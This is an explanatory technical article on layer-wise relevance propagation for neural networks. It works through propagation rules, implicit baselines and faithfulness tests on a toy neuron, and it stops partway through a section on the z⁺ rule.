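# Recent variants of layer-wise relevance propagation: weight-dependent baselines, background-bias correction and rules for transformer attention

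## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and how is its faithfulness tested?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. It starts from one output, such as the score for "rooster", and passes that score backward through the layers until every pixel of the image, or every word of a text, has a share of it, called its *relevance*. The shares of all pixels form a *relevance map*, usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied it to text, medical records and brain scans.

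Much of the interest in LRP comes from models that reach the right answer for a bad reason. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photograph. A relevance map concentrated on the tag would reveal this problem, which accuracy figures would hardly show. But the map only helps if it reflects what the network actually used. The literature calls this property *faithfulness*, and most disputes about LRP concern it.

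### From pixels to a score

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight* that training has fixed, adds up the products together with one further constant, the *bias*, and puts the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. In most image classifiers that the LRP literature studies, the function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For a neuron $k$ with inputs $a_j$, weights $w_{jk}$ and bias $b_k$:

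$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k)$$

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer takes the pixels as input. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the raw total of each neuron is the *logit* of its class. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. LRP normally starts from the logit because a class's probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

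The user can choose to explain any logit, not just the highest. Bach and colleagues gave a digit classifier a handwritten 4 and explained its logits for "4" and "9". The blank area at the top of the digit received strongly positive relevance for "4" but negative relevance for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop.

### Passing relevance back

Suppose that neuron $k$ already holds relevance $R_k$. LRP splits this amount into messages $R_{j \leftarrow k}$, one for each neuron $j$ that fed into $k$. Neuron $j$ in turn adds up the messages from all the neurons that it feeds:

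$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

Repeating the step layer by layer brings the relevance down to the pixels. If every split satisfies the equation on the left, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the logit. This property is called *conservation*. Bach and colleagues defined LRP through these constraints but did not specify how to split the relevance, so many formulas qualify. Each of these formulas is called a *propagation rule*. LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network.

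In practice conservation holds only approximately. A bias contributes to the total $z_k$ without being an input, so its share of the relevance never reaches the layer below. Under the simplest rule the inputs together receive

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

If a neuron's total is 3 and its bias supplies 1 of that, a third of the neuron's relevance disappears. If the bias is negative and the total is positive, the inputs receive more than $R_k$. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs, but this is an extra convention with no basis in the forward computation. Some rules also lose relevance because they add a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and this stabiliser absorbs relevance. Bach and colleagues left it out of their digit experiments because of this leak, which was most noticeable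 when they explained a class other than the digit's own.

### The standard rules

A single neuron with inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and zero bias can show how the rules differ. Its weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If this neuron is the output, the relevance to distribute is 2.

**LRP-0** splits relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the total:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

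The inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a total of 2, so they receive relevances of 3 and −1. Each contribution depends on both the activation and the weight, so an input receives no relevance if it is absent (zero activation) or if the neuron doesn't use it (zero weight).

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that using LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network is identical to *Gradient×Input*, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Each relevance can be written as $R_k = a_k c_k$, with $c_k = 1$ at the output. For an active ReLU neuron $a_k = z_k$, so $a_k$ cancels the denominator in the LRP-0 rule, leaving $R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} c_k$, where the sum runs over active neurons. The chain rule gives the same sum for the derivative. LRP-0 therefore inherits gradient shattering, a weakness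 of gradients in deep networks in which the derivative changes erratically between almost identical inputs, making the map noisy.

**LRP-ε** adds the stabiliser, with the sign of the total:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

ε is meant to damp neurons whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel out. With an exaggerated ε of 2, the example's inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, and half the relevance is lost. In practice, ε is far smaller; Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in one experiment.

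**LRP-γ**, which Samek and colleagues credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, enlarges the positive weights before it computes the shares. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, and the bias treated as one more weight on a constant input of 1:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l (w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)} R_k$$

With γ = 1, the weights 1 and −1 become 2 and −1. The contributions are then 6 and −1, which sum to 5, and the inputs receive 2.4 and −0.4. The rule still gives the opposing input a negative score, but a smaller one, which keeps large, offsetting positive and negative scores from building up over many layers.

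The **αβ rule** handles supporting and opposing contributions in separate fractions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $(\cdot)^-$ keeps only the negative part. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so a reader who moves between papers has to check the sign of β. With α = 2 and β = 1 the example gives 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0 the opposing fraction vanishes and what remains is the **z⁺ rule**:

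$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}^+} R_k$$

The inputs now receive 2 and 0. LRP-γ approaches this result as γ grows without limit. The z⁺ rule is stable and has no parameter to tune, and Samek and colleagues recommend trying it first on an unfamiliar ReLU network.

Both LRP-γ and the αβ rule assume inputs that are zero or positive. ReLU activations satisfy this, but pixels often do not, because preprocessing shifts them around zero. The **z^B rule** exists for the pixel layer and uses the lowest and highest values, $l_i$ and $h_i$, that pixel $i$ can take:

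$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_m \left( x_m w_{mj} - l_m w_{mj}^+ - h_m w_{mj}^- \right)} R_j$$

If 3 and 1 were pixel values on a scale from 0 to 4, both numerators would equal 3, and each pixel would receive 1. The pixel with the negative weight receives positive relevance because it is dark, so it lowers the total much less than it would at 4. This comparison needs a *baseline*, a reference input against which to measure contributions. The other rules also contain baselines, though less visibly.

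| Rule | Input 3, weight 1 | Input 1, weight −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z^B, pixels from 0 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every row shows the same neuron with the same output, but the input with the negative weight receives negative relevance under LRP-0, zero under z⁺ and positive relevance under z^B. All three results are arithmetically correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Choosing one rule over another therefore requires some evidence.

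### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule for the whole network. Practitioners now use different rules for different layers, a combination that Kohlbrenner and colleagues call a composite. A composite uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output, and LRP-γ or the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below them, which slide small filters across the image. At the pixels, it uses either z^B or a "flat" rule that gives every input of a neuron the same share of relevance.

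Near the output, few layers remain between a neuron and the logit, so the function connecting them is simple, and a rule that follows it closely can separate evidence for one class from evidence for another. In lower layers, many non-linear layers lie between a neuron and the logit, which makes the positive or negative effect of a single pixel hard to isolate. Samek and colleagues consider it more practical there to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and a rule that favors positive contributions encourages this.

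Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate both failures with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, which they ran through VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Using LRP-0 in every layer gave a noisy map. Using the z⁺ rule in every layer gave clean maps, but those for "dog" and "cat" were almost the same, because the rule tends to follow whatever activates neurons strongly, regardless of the chosen class. The composite maps separated the two animals. Composites do not always work best, however, since z⁺ in every layer outperformed a composite in a network that answers questions about images. LRP-ε worked well for a text classifier.

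### What counts as a faithful explanation

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used. Samek and colleagues list conservation among the measurable aspects of faithfulness. Conservation gives the relevance scores a unit by requiring them to sum to the logit, but it constrains them little otherwise. For example, VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so with one score per pixel, conservation fixes the sum and leaves 50,175 of the 50,176 scores free.

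Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that a rule can conserve relevance and still mislead. The rule divides the output in proportion to the *absolute* size of each contribution. In the neuron above, this gives 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, but the input that pulled the output down now appears to support it. The flat rule is an even clearer case, since it also conserves relevance but ignores the weights and gives each input 1. Conservation therefore doesn't test whether the scores match the model's behaviour, which requires changing the input and running the model again.

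Bach and colleagues did so with handwritten digits whose pixels were nearly all black or white. They ranked the pixels by relevance, inverted them one after another, and measured the classifier's output, averaged over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set. The score of the correct digit fell sharply when they inverted the pixels with the highest relevance, and very slowly when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero. The *perturbation tests* that researchers now use to compare rules developed from this procedure, which is called pixel flipping.

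*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) turned it into a number. Start from $x^{(0)} = x$, remove the most relevant remaining input at each step (the order "most relevant first", or MoRF), and average the loss of output over $I$ steps:

$$A = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \left( f(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{MoRF}}^{(i)}) \right)$$

A large value means that the output collapsed early. On its own this is ambiguous, as a fragile model may collapse whatever one removes. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) therefore adds the reverse order, "least relevant first" (LeRF), in which a good map should leave the output intact for a long time. The gap between the two curves, averaged over many images, is the *area between perturbation curves*:

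$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x_{\mathrm{LeRF}}^{(k)}) - f(x_{\mathrm{MoRF}}^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

To apply the test to the example neuron, we remove an input by setting it to zero. Under LRP-0, the MoRF order removes the input 3 first, and the output runs 2, 0, 0. The LeRF order removes the input 1 first, and the output runs 2, 3, 0. The differences are 0, 3 and 0, so the score is 1. LRP-γ and z⁺ give different explanations from LRP-0 and from each other, but they also score 1 because they rank the inputs in the same order and a perturbation test depends only on the ranking. Even the faulty split of 1.5 and 0.5 scores 1 for this reason. Exposing the fault requires a neuron with more inputs, where the split would rank a strongly opposing input near the top and removing that input would raise the output when it should fall.

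The score also depends on the model and on how inputs are removed, as well as on the map, so comparing two rules is only meaningful with the same model and the same kind of removal. Bach and colleagues already noted the difficulty of removing inputs from photographs, where a grey patch hides a flower well enough but not a grey road. Researchers still debate how far this undermines the tests.

*Leave-one-out* removes one input at a time and records the change in the output. For the neuron, it gives 2 − 0 = 2 for the input 3 and 2 − 3 = −1 for the input 1. These values match no row of the table, and they add up to 1, so leave-one-out does not conserve the output either. It measures the model's behaviour directly, without any propagation rule, but it misses redundancy. If either of two inputs would be enough for the prediction, removing one of them changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant.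 It also needs a separate run of the model for every input. Samek and colleagues computed it for the words of a question but found that it took too much computation for the pixels of an image.

*Localisation* tests compare the relevance map with a mask or box that a person has drawn around the object, without changing the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues divide the positive relevance inside the box by all positive relevance in the image, then multiply by image area over box area so that small objects carry more weight. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1 on this weighted measure.

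| Rule | ImageNet, VGG-16 | Pascal VOC 2007, CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the pixels) | 1.90 | 2.72 |
| z⁺ in every layer | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 1.35 | 2.13 |

These figures from Kohlbrenner and colleagues are the main quantitative evidence for composite rules. The margin is clear on both datasets, but much of it comes from small objects. Without the weighting, the composite places 71.4% of positive relevance inside the box on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for the z⁺ rule and 69.0% for a composite built on z⁺.

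More fundamentally, a high localisation score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relied on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by painting over either the object or its surroundings with the mean colour. The logit fell further when the object was covered, which supports the assumption on average but not for every image. Bach and colleagues had deliberately avoided judging their maps by object masks. In their digit experiments, some of the most relevant pixels lay outside the digit, and inverting the highest-scoring ones turned a 3 into an 8, so the classifier was using the blank space. Their maps for photographs of aeroplanes also suggested that blue sky contributed to the prediction. If a classifier does depend on the sky, a faithful map must mark the sky and will score worse than one that highlights the aeroplane regardless.

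Later work has developed LRP in three directions. Some researchers derive the baseline, or reference input, from the model's own weights. Others use relevance maps during training to stop an image classifier from relying on the background. Researchers have also had to write new rules for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because the standard rules don't cover layers such as attention and normalisation.

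## What does it mean for a baseline to depend on the weights?

z^B is the only standard propagation rule whose formula shows its baseline. Writing out the baselines of the other rules explains why the rules disagreed about the example neuron, and also explains the aim of WB-LRP ("weight-dependent baseline" LRP), a 2025 variant.

### The hidden baseline

The example neuron has inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1 and no bias, so it computes how far the first input exceeds the second. Take any point $\tilde{x}$ at which this total is exactly zero. Because the total is a weighted sum, the output at the actual input $x$ splits into one term per input, with nothing left over:

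$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, w_i, \qquad \sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

Each input's share is its distance from the baseline $\tilde{x}$ multiplied by its weight. Papers on deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind this view, call $\tilde{x}$ the *root point* because the function is zero there.

For this neuron, the total is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so every root point has the form $(c, c)$. The first input then receives $3 - c$ and the second $c - 1$. Setting these equal to the relevance a rule assigns and solving for $c$ gives that rule's baseline. The table includes the older w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

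| Rule | Baseline | Input 3, weight 1 | Input 1, weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (−1, −1) | 4 | −2 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| z⁺ | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| w² | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| z^B, pixels from 0 to 4 | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

LRP-0 compares the input with an input of zeros. The z⁺ rule lowers the first input to match the second, which is unchanged and so receives no relevance. The w² rule moves both inputs to their midpoint. Whether the second input supports or opposes the output depends on the baseline, because its share changes sign at $c = 1$. Conservation can't determine which sign is right, since the shares add up to 2 for every $c$.

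No earlier layer could have produced the αβ rule's baseline of (−1, −1), because ReLU activations are never negative. The rule also needs every neuron to have both positive and negative contributions. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that holds relevance 12 and receives only the positive contributions 2, 1 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule passes on 24. No root point can produce this split, because shares measured from a root always add up to the neuron's relevance.

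Some rules use a baseline that isn't a root. LRP-ε with ε = 2 assigned the inputs relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which corresponds to the baseline (1.5, 0.5). The neuron still outputs 1 there, which is the amount the stabiliser absorbs. LRP-0 loses relevance to a bias for the same reason, since its baseline is (0, 0), where the neuron's total is its bias.

### One root point for each neuron

Root points were first a way to explain a whole network in one step. If $\tilde{x}$ is an image for which the class score $f$ is zero, a first-order Taylor expansion around it gives

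$$f(x) = \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

and the term for pixel $p$ is its relevance. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate a good root point with a picture of a building. It is the same picture with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched, so that only the building differs between the two. Finding the nearest such image requires a separate optimisation for every explanation, which is slow and may fail. The higher-order terms mostly involve several pixels at once, so the method leaves them out and loses their relevance.

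Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this search with a much easier one for each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs, finds a root of that function and expands around it. Montavon and colleagues apply this to a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that sums their activations. Activations can't be negative, so the output has only one root, where all of them are zero. Expanding around it gives each neuron relevance equal to its activation. One layer down, many different inputs bring a neuron's total to zero, so one of these roots has to be chosen.

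One way to describe the choice is as a direction $v$. Starting at the actual input, move against $v$ until the total reaches zero:

$$\tilde{x} = x - t\,v, \qquad t = \frac{\sum_i x_i w_i + b}{\sum_i v_i w_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{v_i w_i}{\sum_m v_m w_m}\, R$$

The length of $v$ cancels, so the direction alone determines the shares. With $v = x$ and no bias, the formula is LRP-0.

If inputs can take any value, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root. The shortest path to it runs along the weight vector, so $v = w$. For the example neuron the path starts at (3, 1) and runs against (1, −1), lowering the first input and raising the second by equal amounts, and it reaches a total of zero at (2, 2). Putting $v = w$ into the formula for the shares, and adding up over the neurons $j$ that input $i$ feeds, gives the w² rule:

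$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_m w_{mj}^2} R_j$$

The nearest root may be an impossible input. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1 and inputs 0 and 3 has an output of 3. Its nearest root is (−1.2, 2.4), which no ReLU layer could produce because −1.2 is negative. The w² rule also assigns 2.4 of the 3 units of relevance to the first input, even though that input is zero.

For inputs that can't be negative, Montavon and colleagues therefore search a narrower set of points. They hold the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrink those with positive weights toward zero by a common factor. This gives the z⁺ rule, which assigns shares of 0 and 3 to the neuron with inputs 0 and 3. In the original example, it lowers the first input from 3 to 1, giving the baseline (1, 1). For pixels, which have a lowest and a highest value, they use the z^B rule, which searches toward the point where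 each pixel takes the value least favourable to the neuron. With a scale from 0 to 4, that point is (0, 4), and the total reaches zero at (2, 2) on the path from (3, 1). That baseline happens to match the w² rule's, but for the input (4, 2) the z^B shares are about 1.33 and 0.67, while the w² shares remain 1 and 1.

### What positive relevance costs

The w², z⁺ and z^B rules are designed never to turn a positive output into negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues call a relevance map *consistent* if it conserves the output and contains no negative scores. When the network detects nothing, a consistent map has to be empty, whereas a map that only conserves the output can contain positive and negative scores that cancel. They acknowledge that consistency is a weak requirement, since a map that places all relevance on the first pixel of every image also meets it.

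They also state the drawback of positivity, which is that it treats the model as having no contradictory evidence. In the example neuron, the second input lowers the output from 3 to 2, but the z⁺ rule assigns it 0 and the w² rule assigns it 1. *When Explanations Lie* mentions that researchers have used the z⁺ rule to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The resulting maps can't mark regions that counted against the diagnosis.

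Montavon and colleagues tested their rules on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 if it contained no digit from 0 to 3. They compared the w² and z^B rules with two older methods: squared gradients, and a Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value.

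All four methods placed most of the relevance on the right digit. Squared gradients also marked the empty border of the image. The whole-network expansion marked only parts of the digit and lost a large fraction of the relevance. Under both deep Taylor rules, the relevance added up to the network's output, as the theory predicts, but the maps were blurry. The z^B maps lined up well with the strokes, while the w² maps were somewhat misaligned, which makes sense because the w² rule splits each neuron's relevance in the same proportions for every image.

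This is decent evidence that the rules have the properties they were derived to have. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the comparison covered only the maps' appearance, conservation and positivity, with no perturbation test. The proofs also apply only to networks with one hidden layer and zero or negative biases. The bias condition guarantees that an all-zero input is a root. In a deeper network, the exact function linking a neuron's inputs to its relevance is unknown, so Montavon and colleagues substitute an approximation that they call a relevance model.

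### Which baselines use the weights, and which the input?

A simple check is to change the inputs or the weights of the example neuron while keeping its output at 2. Each cell below gives the baseline, followed by the relevance of each input.

| Inputs and weights | LRP-0 | z⁺ | w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 0): 3, −1 | (1, 1): 2, 0 | (2, 2): 1, 1 |
| (4, 2) and (1, −1) | (0, 0): 4, −2 | (2, 2): 2, 0 | (3, 3): 1, 1 |
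| (3, 1) and (2, −4) | (0, 0): 6, −4 | (2, 1): 2, 0 | (2.8, 1.4): 0.4, 1.6 |

LRP-0 always uses zero as its baseline, the input value it treats as neutral, so the baseline depends on neither the weights nor the input. The weights still affect the relevance scores, because the rule multiplies each input's distance from zero by its weight. Zero may be a sensible neutral value for a ReLU activation, where it means that a feature is absent. It is harder to defend for a pixel, where zero can mean black or mid-grey, depending on the preprocessing.

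The w² baseline changes in every row, so its position depends on both the inputs and the weights. But when the inputs rise from (3, 1) to (4, 2), the baseline rises by the same amounts, so the distances between input and baseline stay the same, and so do the shares. The input affects these shares only through the size of the output, and the weights alone determine how that output is divided.

The z⁺ baseline also moves in every row, but here the input does influence how relevance is divided. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* describes the z⁺ split as based on "both the input vector and the weights". The table doesn't show this because the example neuron has only one input with a positive weight, which receives all the relevance. With two such inputs, the one with the larger contribution would receive the larger share. The signs of the weights determine which inputs move toward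 zero to reach the root, and their sizes determine only how far those inputs move.

### WB-LRP

*WB-LRP* (Li, Liang and Zheng, 2025) appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. Searches found no public abstract, author copy or code, so the formula for the new baseline and the experimental results remain unchecked. The description below relies on a short summary in *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about LRP for image transformers.

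According to that summary, existing LRP rules imply baselines that disregard either the model's weights or the features of the sample. The table shows this for LRP-0, which measures from zero whatever the weights are, and for the w² rule, which divides relevance without regard to the sample. The z⁺ rule is harder to reconcile with the claim, since its baseline depends on both the weights and the input. Li and colleagues may exclude it because only the signs of the weights set its baseline's direction, or their claim may concern a narrower group of rules than the summary suggests. The w² rule already had a weight-dependent baseline ten years earlier, so whatever WB-LRP adds must lie in how it combines the weights with the sample.

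Nishankar and colleagues also report that making the baseline weight-dependent changes which evidence receives credit in the map. This follows from the arithmetic above, where moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 2) turned an opposing input into a supporting one. WB-LRP would still have to beat z⁺ and the composites in perturbation tests to show that the new map is more faithful. According to the summary, the analysis covers "flat" networks, a word that Nishankar and colleagues use elsewhere for transformers that keep one resolution throughout. It is unclear whether they also mean ordinary convolutional networks, which reduce the resolution as they go.

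In practice, LRP users do choose the implicit baseline, often without noticing, although the summary describes it as "not a free choice". In the example neuron, raising γ from zero moves the LRP-γ baseline from (0, 0) toward (1, 1). Nishankar and colleagues set γ to 0.25 in most layers of their method, which would put the example neuron's baseline at about (0.27, 0.27). They concede that theory doesn't determine this setting, although the final map depends on it.

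### Learning the baseline from data, or choosing it by hand

Kindermans and colleagues argued in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), which introduced PatternAttribution, that the weights may be the wrong source for a direction. A trained weight vector has to detect the signal and also cancel whatever disturbs it, and the cancelling can turn the vector away from the direction in which the signal varies.

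The two-dimensional example in the PatternAttribution paper uses the weights 1 and −1. The first input contains a signal plus noise, and the second contains the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so training arrives at these weights. An input of (3, 1) consists of a signal of 2 and noise of 1. Without the signal it would be (1, 1), which PatternAttribution uses as the baseline. The first input therefore gets a share of 2 and the second a share of 0.

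In the notation used above, PatternAttribution replaces $v$ with a direction $a$ estimated from data. For a linear neuron with output $y$,

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}, \qquad R_i = a_i w_i\, R$$

and the shares conserve relevance because $\sum_i a_i w_i = 1$. For a ReLU neuron, the estimate uses only the inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues also proposed a way to check a candidate direction: subtract the estimated signal from the input and see how well a linear function of the remainder can still predict the neuron's output. If it predicts well, the estimate has missed part of the signal. LRP theory offers no comparable test for its root points.

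The baseline (1, 1) matches the z⁺ baseline here, but it would change with different data. If the two inputs varied independently and by the same amount, the covariance would be proportional to the weights, $a$ would be (0.5, −0.5), and the baseline would move to (2, 2), as under the w² rule. PatternAttribution therefore reduces to the w² rule when the inputs to a neuron are uncorrelated and equally variable. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which suggests that the weight vector is a poor guide to the signal in images.

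A drawback of PatternAttribution is that estimating $a$ from two different datasets can produce two different explanations for the same network and image. The second input's share of zero also correctly describes where the signal comes from, but leave-one-out showed that the neuron does use that input. A method can therefore identify the signal correctly and still fall short of faithfulness as measured by a perturbation test.

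DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), lets the user choose a reference input. It runs the network once on that input and explains the difference between the actual output and the reference output. For a linear neuron, an input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the reference, the same expression as before, except that the reference need not be a root. With the reference (1, 0), the example neuron outputs 1, and the contributions are 2 and −1, which sum to the difference of 1. If the reference falls where the ReLU is inactive, DeepLIFT rescales the contributions to match the change in output. With the reference (0, 1), the total before the ReLU is −1 and the output is 0. The actual input raises the total by 3 but the output by only 2, so the first input's contribution shrinks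 from 3 to 2.

Running the network on the reference also gives every hidden neuron a reference activation, so these activations all come from the same input. In LRP, the root point can differ from neuron to neuron, even within a layer. If a second neuron receives the same inputs, 3 and 1, with weights 1 and 1, the z⁺ rule measures them from (0, 0) for that neuron and from (1, 1) for the original one. Montavon and colleagues' notation reflects this by giving each neuron its own root point. Each comparison makes sense for its own neuron, but there may be no single image that produces all the root points.

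DeepLIFT has the advantage that users can see the baseline and argue about it, which also makes one blind spot easy to find. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use a blank image as the reference, so a blank pixel doesn't differ from its reference and receives no relevance, whatever the network does with it. The digit classifier of Bach and colleagues did use the blank space, and a relevance map computed against a blank reference would have missed this.

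## Does theory single out a right way to use the weights?

The argument for the baselines above comes from deep Taylor decomposition, which several papers also cite as a reason to trust LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) found that the theory determines very little. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the theory yields Gradient×Input, and if they may move with the input, it can justify almost any relevance map.

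### Fixed and moving root points

The result comes from applying the decomposition to one layer and then to the next. Suppose hidden neuron $k$ has activation $a_k$, and the output changes at rate $c_k$ when $a_k$ changes. Expanding the output around a root point $\tilde{a}$ gives the neuron the relevance

$$R_k = c_k\,(a_k - \tilde{a}_k)$$

To go one layer further down, deep Taylor decomposition treats this relevance as a function of the activations and differentiates it:

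$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_m} = c_k \left( \delta_{km} - \frac{\partial \tilde{a}_k}{\partial a_m} \right)$$

Here $\delta_{km}$ is 1 if $k = m$ and 0 otherwise. The last term measures how the root point shifts when the activations change. If the root point stays put, this term is zero and only $c_k$ remains. Repeating the step down to the pixels then multiplies the same derivatives as the chain rule does, so with one fixed root point per layer the relevance of pixel $i$ is

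$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

This is Gradient×Input measured from $\tilde{x}$ instead of zero, and it has the same noise problem that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to solve.

If the root point moves, the theory does not limit how fast or in which direction. For example, consider a small network with three inputs of values 3, 1 and 1, a hidden layer that copies them, and an output neuron that subtracts the second value from the first and ignores the third. The output is 2. Any point where the first two values are equal is a root of the output neuron, so we can set both to the third value, which is 1 here. The first hidden neuron then receives a relevance of 2 and the second receives 0, as under the z⁺ rule.

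But the first neuron's relevance is now the function $a_1 - a_3$, which depends on the third input. One layer down, (3, 1, 3) is a root of this function, and relative to that root the first input contributes 0 and the third contributes 2. The second neuron's relevance is $a_3 - a_2$, which is already zero, and expanding it around (2, 1, 1) adds nothing. All the relevance ends up on the third input, which has no effect on the network's output. The map still counts as consistent in the sense of Montavon and colleagues, because it conserves the output and has no negative scores.

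The propagation rules in use replace the exact relevance function with a relevance model, which treats each neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, so an input with zero weight receives no relevance. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient. The relevance model requires the root point to lie in the same piece as the input, because a first-order expansion is otherwise unreliable. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with depth.

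Restricting the biases to zero or below doesn't help either. A neuron with weight 1 and bias −1 outputs 2 for an input of 3, and 0 for an input of 0. The neuron is inactive at an input of 0, so its gradient there is zero, and an expansion with that point as its root would assign no relevance.

Sixt and Landgraf fed 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. They compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input, which must match if the two points share a linear piece. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% matched, and none of the four rules they tested reached the required 100%. At 13.85% of the LRP-γ root points, the network's output was the same as at the original input, so comparing the two points could not have explained the output. These results refute a guarantee that the root points share the input's linear piece, but they give little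 indication of how large the errors are in trained classifiers because they come from one random network.

A derivation from deep Taylor decomposition is therefore not evidence that z⁺ or LRP-γ maps are faithful, although this doesn't show that they are unfaithful. Sixt and Landgraf contrast the theory with Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley values, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

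The weights don't change after training, so a baseline that depends only on them is the same for every input, and the method reduces to the gradient times a distance. A baseline that also depends on the sample, as WB-LRP's apparently does, avoids this problem, but the theory then permits nearly everything. The same is true of the w² rule, whose baseline also changes with the input. Any reason to prefer one of these input-dependent baselines over another has to come from outside the theory.

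### Why z⁺ maps barely depend on the class

An earlier paper, *When Explanations Lie*, had identified a more specific problem with the z⁺ rule. For each layer, the rule's shares form a matrix $Z$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the fraction of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to input $i$. Passing the output relevance $r$ down through $n$ layers means multiplying by all the matrices:

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$$

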